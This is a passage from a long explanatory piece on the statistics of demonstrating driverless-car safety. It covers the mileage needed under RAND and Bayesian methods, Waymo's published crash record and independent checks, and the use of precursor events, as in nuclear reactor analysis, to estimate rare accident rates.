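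A regulator could also require only a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. Such a test shows that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than a chosen margin. If the margin is 10% and the cars are really 20% safer, the requirement falls from 11.3 billion miles to about 5 billion. But all these figures are based on a fixed, exactly known death rate for human drivers. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because manufacturers built safer vehicles, and it could fall further during a long test.

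### Injuries and crashes

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so tests that count them are much shorter. Kalra and Paddock use human-driver rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times in brackets are for the same 100 cars.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
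| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The number of events required is about the same across each row. Reported crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, so counting crashes instead of deaths reduces the miles needed by a factor of 174.

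Ten million miles can be enough to show that a driverless fleet crashes less often than human drivers, who report about 19 crashes over that distance. A fleet that crashes half as often has a 75% chance of recording 11 or fewer, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. When the report came out, Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, which is true of deaths but too strong for crashes.

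In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested that it might be better to count crashes than deaths. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop a crash from becoming fatal. By his reading of the RAND graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show within a year that they crash no more often than human drivers.

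Crashes would then be a surrogate measure, a more frequent event that testers count in place of deaths. This works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash was three times as likely to kill, they would easily pass a test based on crash rates while causing 50% more deaths.

For human drivers, the crash rate is also less certain than the death rate. One study cited by Kalra and Paddock suggests that people fail to report about a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes, which would put the true crash rate near 382 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that crashed as often as human drivers but reported every crash would appear to crash twice as often.

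### Larger fleets

RAND's figures in years are based on a fleet of only 100 cars. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones, who works on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

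Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify allowing mass operation in the first place. A fleet of 100,000 cars can exist only after a regulator has approved it. Strigini compared this to certifying a new type of aircraft before it has an accident record. Strigini and Littlewood had made the same argument about airliners in 1993.

A larger fleet drives the required miles sooner, so the public bears the same risk in less time. It also covers more miles before anyone can react to a problem. Suppose the cars are three times as deadly as human drivers and investigators need three months to establish this after the first deaths. In those months, Jones's fleet would drive 156 million miles and kill about five people, while the 100 test cars would drive 5.5 million miles and probably kill nobody.

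If driverless cars turn out to be as safe as human drivers, gathering the evidence causes no extra deaths, because people would have died at the same rate in ordinary cars. If they are safer, delaying their use until there is proof leads to more deaths. Strigini mentions another RAND report that supports rapid adoption for this reason. He notes that such a policy transfers risk between present and future road users, which raises an ethical question that a sample-size calculation can't settle.

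Test drivers can protect the public, but the resulting safety record reflects both the car and the driver. Developers therefore have to work out what the car would have done alone each time the driver took over. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other methods, including simulation, tests of particular traffic scenarios and limited pilot studies. In the pilots, developers, insurers, government and consumers would share liability, and regulators would revise the rules as evidence came in.

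### Adding confidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses miles as the only evidence, but developers normally have other reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes those reasons through conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst case for any part of the prior that the assessor does not specify.

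In their version, the assessor must supply two beliefs. One is a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The other is a lower limit on that rate, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. For a given test result, their first theorem gives the prior that leaves the least confidence that the death rate is below a required bound, p.

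When nobody has died in the test, the reasoning is fairly simple. The pessimist puts no probability on rates between ε and p, because these would make the claim true. The share θ has to be at ε or below, and the pessimist puts all of it exactly at ε, where a test without deaths is least likely and so does least to support the claim. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. There the claim is false, but a test without deaths is as likely as it can be for a car that misses the bound. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after n miles without a death is then at least

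θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate and the goal, ε, to a hundredth of that, about 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.11. A car at the goal rate has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, which is 2.11 times the 47% chance for a car at the human rate. The test therefore needs about 69 million miles without a death. That is a quarter of the RAND figure and would take the 100 cars a little over three years.

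By the formula, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence that the cars meet the goal needs 476 million miles. One who starts with 50% confidence needs 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure.

The test needs fewer miles because the assessor starts with a prior confidence of 90%, which has to come from other sources. Completing the 69 million miles without a death raises that confidence to 95%. The road test by itself is weak evidence, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass it almost half the time.

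Zhao and colleagues hope to get this prior confidence from separate safety subsystems that can stop the car when the main driving software fails. These subsystems can be simple enough, with no machine learning, for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would look at how many similar subsystems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults, make some allowance for poor records, and add the results of simulated driving. Littlewood and Strigini found that manufacturers of safety-critical software seldom had records of this kind. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support strong enough prior beliefs still needs investigation.

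A goal of a hundredth of the human death rate is also very ambitious while human drivers share the road. The human rate includes deaths caused by other drivers, and a driverless car cannot avoid every vehicle that runs a red light. If more than 1% of deaths come from crashes that no car could avoid or make survivable, the goal is out of reach. For an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet a more modest goal of half the human rate, the formula gives 137 million miles. If the goal is only 20% below the human rate, it gives 343 million, more than the RAND figure. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

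A single death during the test changes the result far more. With the same 90% confidence in the hundredfold goal, the theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the human benchmark, compared with about 435 million by the classical calculation. Under the pessimistic prior, a car that meets the goal is now at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the test car is not that safe. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure, although the floor hardly matters if there are no deaths during the test.

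### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini accepts that this is usually untrue, but he thinks the calculations are still useful because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. In the journal version of their study, Kalra and Paddock added that developers will probably improve their cars during a test lasting several years, so even more miles may be needed.

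Driverless car software can change often. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses 648 crash reports from the driverless taxi company Waymo, which cover three software versions in less than a year. If a developer released a new version every four months and restarted the count each time, it would need nearly 3,800 cars driving day and night to complete 275 million miles on each version.

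Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems wasteful, but keeping them assumes that the update did no harm. A record of steady improvement cannot rule out harm because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a forecast based on the past trend would miss a bad update until failures started to appear.

Their second theorem allows partial credit for the old miles. The assessor states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the theorem again gives the most pessimistic prior. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident of the hundredfold goal before those miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the human benchmark at 95% confidence. It needs about 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, and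 around 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident, which is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch.

The last result seems paradoxical because the assessor has more evidence than before yet requires a longer test. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal, but can judge the new version only by comparison with the old one, with a 20% chance that the update made things worse. In the most pessimistic case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one only just misses the human benchmark. A longer clean record for the old version eventually makes the required test even longer, because it fits the assumption that the old version was nearly perfect. Someone with independent reasons to be 90% confident in the new version could ignore the old record and ask for 69 million miles again. Zhao and colleagues warn against discarding evidence, but they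 see value in comparing the two results.

The same theorem applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. The assessor then needs a probability that the new roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

Assessors also need to know what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening in a safe manoeuvre or allowing a dangerous one. A coarse log might record only that the monitor failed.

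They assume 90% prior confidence that the monitor fails on at most about 1 decision in 10 billion, and require 95% confidence after the test. Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. The monitor then has to make enough further correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. In one of their examples, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analysis that takes account of the failure type requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one that ignores it.

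The gap can also be infinite if the assessor sets a floor for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. The pessimistic prior may then give a good monitor no chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A single such error would show that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes could restore confidence. A floor for each type avoids this, but assessors would need evidence about how rarely even the best monitors make each kind of error.

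Using the coarse log with the most pessimistic prior can give a result that is far too optimistic, even though the assessor may believe it is conservative. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the analysis for every combination of failure types that could have produced the log and using the lowest resulting confidence.

Recording the types requires simulation as well as better logging, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, and Salako and Muhammad assume that the resulting judgements are correct. They use illustrative failure rates per decision and don't convert them to deaths per mile. Their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions.

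They also examine the case where the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. As the run of correct decisions grows, confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without failures could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the car has spent a long time in easy conditions, and under the most pessimistic prior the second explanation becomes increasingly likely.

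## Waymo's record after 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's test fleet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is close to the distance required by the simplest test in the RAND report, which is 275 million miles without a death. Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes on a website, the Safety Impact hub, which compares them with human driving in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

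Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate. It counts more common outcomes, and its cars do much better on them than human drivers.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
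| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Waymo reports the rates, the percentages and the number of crashes avoided (55, 357 and 841), and the counts in the table follow from these. A crash counts regardless of who caused it, and its severity is that of the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

With only three serious crashes, the true rate is uncertain. Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer crashes would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which three or more would. These limits are 0.6 and 8.8 crashes, or 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles. For the percentage difference, Waymo pools its own crashes with the human ones and applies the Clopper-Pearson limits to its share of the total. Because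 the human sample is so large, this gives almost the same result as dividing the Poisson limits by 58, which puts the reduction in serious crashes between 85% and 99%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The crash counts for human drivers come from police records and their mileage comes from state traffic data, both for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits both datasets to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for location, because a taxi service does more of its driving in busy districts, where crash rates are higher.

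Suppose drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. At those rates, a taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre would average 5.2. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells instead of two districts. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

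Waymo also corrects the human injury rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction for serious or airbag crashes, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

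The data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that driverless car companies must send to NHTSA. The comparison excludes cases where nothing touched the Waymo or where it was legally parked, since police records don't include such vehicles either.

### Larger differences need fewer miles

A fleet can establish a difference between two rates in fewer miles when the outcome is more common or the difference is larger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the second point when Waymo's cars still had trained drivers on board for most of their mileage. The size of the difference is the main reason Waymo could reach firm conclusions so much sooner than the RAND figures for a 20% improvement suggested.

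The table below shows how far a fleet must drive to have at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is below the human rate. The first three rows use exact Poisson probabilities, and the last two use the approximation from the RAND report. The human rates for the first three outcomes come from Waymo. The human rate for fatal crashes comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. The study counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on non-freeway roads in the urban areas around four of Waymo's cities.

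| True reduction | Any injury (3.77 per million miles) | Airbag deployed (1.61) | Serious injury or death (0.214) | Death (0.022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 million miles | 1.9 million | 14 million | 136 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 3.9 million | 29 million | 286 million |
| 50% | 5.2 million | 12 million | 91 million | 880 million |
| 20% | 33 million | 77 million | 580 million | 5.6 billion |
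| 5% | 620 million | 1.5 billion | 11 billion | 107 billion |

Detecting a given reduction in deaths takes about 170 times as many miles as detecting the same reduction in injuries of any severity. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 41 times as many miles as detecting a 95% reduction. For small reductions, the miles required grow roughly with the inverse square of the reduction, so detecting a 5% reduction takes 19 times as many miles as detecting a 20% reduction.

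In Atlanta, Waymo has driven enough miles to show a reduction in less severe crashes, but not in serious ones. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there, with 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, both statistically significant. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none. That is a 100% reduction, but drivers with the ordinary human crash rate would also have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes.

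More data on human drivers would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Waymo took an earlier result, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and recalculated the interval for human samples of different sizes. The difference from human drivers remained significant with a human sample of only 10 million miles, and the interval barely changed beyond 100 million miles. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's crash count, which is smaller than the human one.

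### Why deaths are still too few to compare

At the RAND report's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.96 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash with a Waymo, human drivers would have had a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

However, that calculation uses the wrong unit for a fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. That is one death in 200 miles, but each car has been in one fatal crash in 100 miles. A count of the crashes involving a Waymo is a count of crashed vehicles, so the human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice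 as dangerous as it is.

The human figure from Teoh and colleagues is in the right unit, fatal-crash involvements. It works out at 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the RAND death rate, so human drivers would be expected to have 6.0 involvements over Waymo's distance. The probability of having none at that rate is 0.25%, so a record with no fatal crashes would have been clearly significant.

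Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. According to NBC Bay Area reporter Shaban, it was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then ran him over and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported from local coverage.

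A third death followed in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and threw him into the opposite lane, where he hit a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash happened after the hub's June cut-off and outside its five areas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

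Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, also counts three fatal crashes up to August 2026. He runs a Texas law firm that seeks clients injured in such crashes, but he based his count on NHTSA's files. He says the early accounts don't settle who was responsible. The number may have risen since then. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported on 16 November 2026 that a crash that day involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries.

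Two of these crashes fall within the hub's areas and dates. If human drivers would have been in six, the chance of two or fewer is 6.3%, so the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. This fits with Waymo's explanation that it lacks the miles to report deaths separately. With no further fatal crashes, the difference would become significant at about 286 million miles, which Waymo would reach less than a month after June at its rate of 4 million miles a week. With one more, it would take about 352 million. Repeating the test every few million miles would also increase the chance of a false positive.

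The figure of six expected fatal involvements is rough, and it is probably too high for human drivers on Waymo's routes because crashes on slower streets are less likely to kill. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't show that it has reduced deaths by the same proportion. By the hub's definitions, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of Waymo's three crashes in the most severe category. In the human benchmarks, about one in ten crashes in that category is fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish that Waymo's ratio is different, but in both fatal crashes someone else ran into the Waymo, and a better driving system can do little about that. Serious injuries are still a much better proxy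 for deaths than minor damage is.

Waymo has tried to supplement its driving record with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on how realistic the reconstructions are, and they provide little evidence about new kinds of crash that a driverless car might cause.

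### Insurance claims

Liability claims are another surrogate measure, because people normally claim against the driver they hold responsible. Claims also capture some crashes that nobody reports to the police. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on two studies that compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes.

In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, the absence of injury claims over that distance put the upper bound on their rate at about 0.8 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Some injury claims had therefore appeared by then, so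 their absence from the first study was partly a result of the short distance.

Teoh and colleagues mention that claims data are hard for outsiders to get and may cover only certain places and periods. Claims also can't be used to estimate deaths, because one serious crash may lead to several claims and a fatal crash may lead to no claims against Waymo.

### Objections and an independent check

The most obvious objection is that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Waymo responds that the crash reports are public, that anyone can download the data behind the comparisons, and that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. However, the mileage figures come only from Waymo, and no federal rule requires companies to report them.

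The IIHS study is the main independent assessment, although it also has to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues examined NHTSA crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the Waymo had been an ordinary car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

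This left 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to exclude, because with all 372 included, Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than people. But for Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 of the other 308 crashes.

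The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the reduction was 76% in the IIHS study and 90% on Waymo's hub. The human benchmark there was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 on the hub. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark, even though it includes minor injuries that might never reach a police report, which makes the comparison harsh on Waymo.

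IIHS has some ties to Waymo, which lists it among its research partners, and Teoh and Kidd had helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind. Even so, they used a different method. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale but calls federal data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

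Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, so its count may miss some serious crashes. When Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. Teoh and colleagues list two driverless Waymo crashes up to 2024 that the company had reported as serious, and Reyes found four more Waymo crashes with a similar label between June 2025 and July 2026. Adding the two fatal crashes makes eight. Some of these may fall outside the hub's areas or dates, and neither source covers early 2025. But even eight serious crashes would be 86% fewer than the 58 expected.

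Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, and crashes with an empty Waymo were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo responds that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Its airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

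### Software versions, freeways and the choice of driver

Waymo combines crashes from every software version since its driverless service began. The company defends this by saying that studies of other safety technology do the same, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. This leaves open whether the current version is as safe as the average one.

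In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over about 170 million miles. The June update reported 94% fewer over 220 million. Both percentages correspond to about three serious crashes, the same number as at 271 million miles. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have had no serious crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 20. Late police reports could still change this.

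A single software version can also build up its own record fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers the 14 million miles needed for a zero-failure test of serious crashes in three and a half weeks. The same test for fatal crashes takes about eight months, and Waymo may well have changed the software by then. Waymo says it uses simulation and other tests to decide whether a release is safe enough before deployment, then uses the crash data to check those decisions later.

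The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. It therefore could not have shown how the cars would perform at higher speeds. California has since banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The five areas in the comparison also get little snow.

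Critics of the benchmark point out that it includes drunk and distracted drivers and many old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* asks for a comparison with recent cars that have driver-assistance features. The second Swiss Re study had already made that comparison using insurance claims. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars, only slightly smaller reductions than against drivers in general. These percentages imply that people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

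A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in simulations but cannot derive a crash rate from it. It argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars affect present-day traffic. That benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the service, since the taxis replace ordinary driving. But the safety gain is smaller than the headline figures for someone who would otherwise drive sober in a new car.

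Ride-hailing drivers might be a closer match. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven Ubers, using only about a million Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, while the rate for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, was significantly higher. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate an up-to-date rate, so its results can't be taken as evidence about other driverless cars.

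## Near misses and other precursors counted in place of accidents

Deaths are still too rare to judge Waymo by, so researchers compare its injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers. Engineers in other fields go further and count events that harmed nobody. A precursor is a less serious event on the path to an accident, such as a near miss. If an accident happens only when a further lapse follows a precursor, then

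accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor leads to an accident.

The second factor is the conditional probability of an accident once the precursor has happened. Testers can sometimes measure both factors when the accident is too rare to count.

Suppose doctors at a hospital enter a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and a pharmacist who checks them all misses 1 dangerous dose in 100. One prescription in 100,000 then gives a patient a dangerous dose. Estimating that rate directly to within 28% would take about 48 accidents, or 4.8 million prescriptions. The hospital could instead count the doctors' errors in 96,000 prescriptions, which would give about 96 errors and a margin of 20%. It could also slip 9,600 fake dangerous doses into the pharmacist's work, which would give about 96 misses and another 20% margin. Independent margins combine as the square root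 of the sum of their squares, so the product of the two rates has a margin of about 28%. The hospital gets the same precision from about 1/45 as many prescriptions, including the fake ones.

The saving comes entirely from the fake doses. If the hospital watched only real prescriptions and the pharmacist caught all 96 dangerous doses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3.1% by the rule of three. Multiplying this by the rate of dangerous doses, 1 in 1,000, gives a bound of 3.1 accidents per 100,000 prescriptions. Applying the rule of three directly to 96,000 prescriptions without an accident gives the same bound. Counting precursors helps only if the probability that a precursor becomes an accident comes from another source, such as an experiment, another hospital's records or an engineering model.

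If that probability is wrong, the estimated accident rate is wrong by the same factor. Fake doses may be easier to spot than real mistakes. If the pharmacist misses 5% of the real mistakes, the true accident rate is five times the estimate. Planting more fake doses of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### How close reactors came to core damage

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors to core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel is seriously damaged. A review committee had recommended such analysis the year before, and the NRC set up the programme shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

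Plant operators must by law report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the conditions of their licence. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor screens these reports and drops about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant that starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. They mark the equipment that actually failed as failed, leave the other equipment at its usual failure probabilities, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

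If something disturbs the reactor, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power, and a breaker then kept one emergency generator disconnected for almost two and a half hours. Nothing worse happened, but analysts put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. If operators instead find a broken pump during a test, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time the pump was out of action.

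An event counts as a precursor if this figure is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls precursors of at least 1 in 10,000 "important" and those of at least 1 in 1,000 "significant", and it reports the significant ones to Congress. The threshold for disturbances can be higher, because it depends on how well the plant copes with a loss of its normal cooling. The figure for a 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant was 6 in a million, but the fire did not count because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 reports that year. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection.

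The most serious recent case is Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In February 2002 its operator found cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked out and eaten away the lid's carbon steel. According to NRC historians, only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold the pressure. Congress's auditing office called it the nuclear industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

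NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) shows how analysts got from a hole in a lid to a probability. They asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, combined the answers with estimates of how fast it grew, and compared the results with the strength of the metal. This gave a 3% chance that the lid would have failed during that year and caused a large leak, 6,000 times the normal figure. After a large leak, pumps have to recirculate water from a sump at the bottom of the building, and the operator had found debris and unsuitable paint that could clog it. Analysts put the chance of a clogged sump at 20% and the chance that the pumps would then fail at 80%:

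0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048.

Other sequences of failures brought the total to about 6 in 1,000. With a sound lid, the best estimate for the sump problem was only a few in a million, because a plant rarely needs its sump. Assessing each fault separately would have missed most of the danger.

The analysts multiplied three probabilities, none of which came from counting. Their answer ranged from several in 1,000 to several in 100, depending on the assumed chance of sump failure. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years before anyone found the damage, so for most of that time the lid was not counted as a precursor. GAO's report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector saw in 2000.

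### From individual events to an accident rate

If 1,000 events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, about one of them should do so. Analysts can therefore estimate the expected number of accidents by adding up the probability of core damage given each precursor.

Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Each of those two had an estimated probability of leading to core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which implies a total of between 0.0003 and 0.003 expected core-damage accidents across the industry in ten years. With roughly 100 operating reactors, that is at most about 3 in a million per reactor-year. The rule of three, applied to the same decade without an accident, gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The precursor estimate is at least a thousand times lower, and nearly all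 of the difference comes from the models of what would have happened after each precursor.

Those models were the main point of dispute when the NRC published its first results in 1982. Analysts had gone through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated a core-damage rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, reviewed the work and concluded that the figure was thirty times too high. It argued that the models didn't match the real equipment and underestimated operators' ability to improvise. It also allowed for repairs made after earlier accidents. And it counted later years of operation but not the precursors from those years, which would lower the estimate even if the true rate were no lower.

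In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo, Minogue (1983) accepted part of the criticism. The contractors lowered their estimate by only about a quarter, but Minogue thought the core-damage rate was the least reliable product of the programme. Analysts can observe how often the first fault in a sequence occurs, but the probabilities of later failures depend increasingly on extrapolation. For example, the failure rate of one backup cooling system was based on eight events, so its margin of error from chance alone is about 70%.

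Minogue therefore ranked picking out the most dangerous sequences of failures first among the programme's uses, followed by finding sequences that earlier risk studies had missed, and then estimating the accident rate. This order seems right for precursors in general, because a thirtyfold error ruins an estimate of the rate, but the worst events usually still stand out from thousands of trivial ones.

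### Near misses on the road

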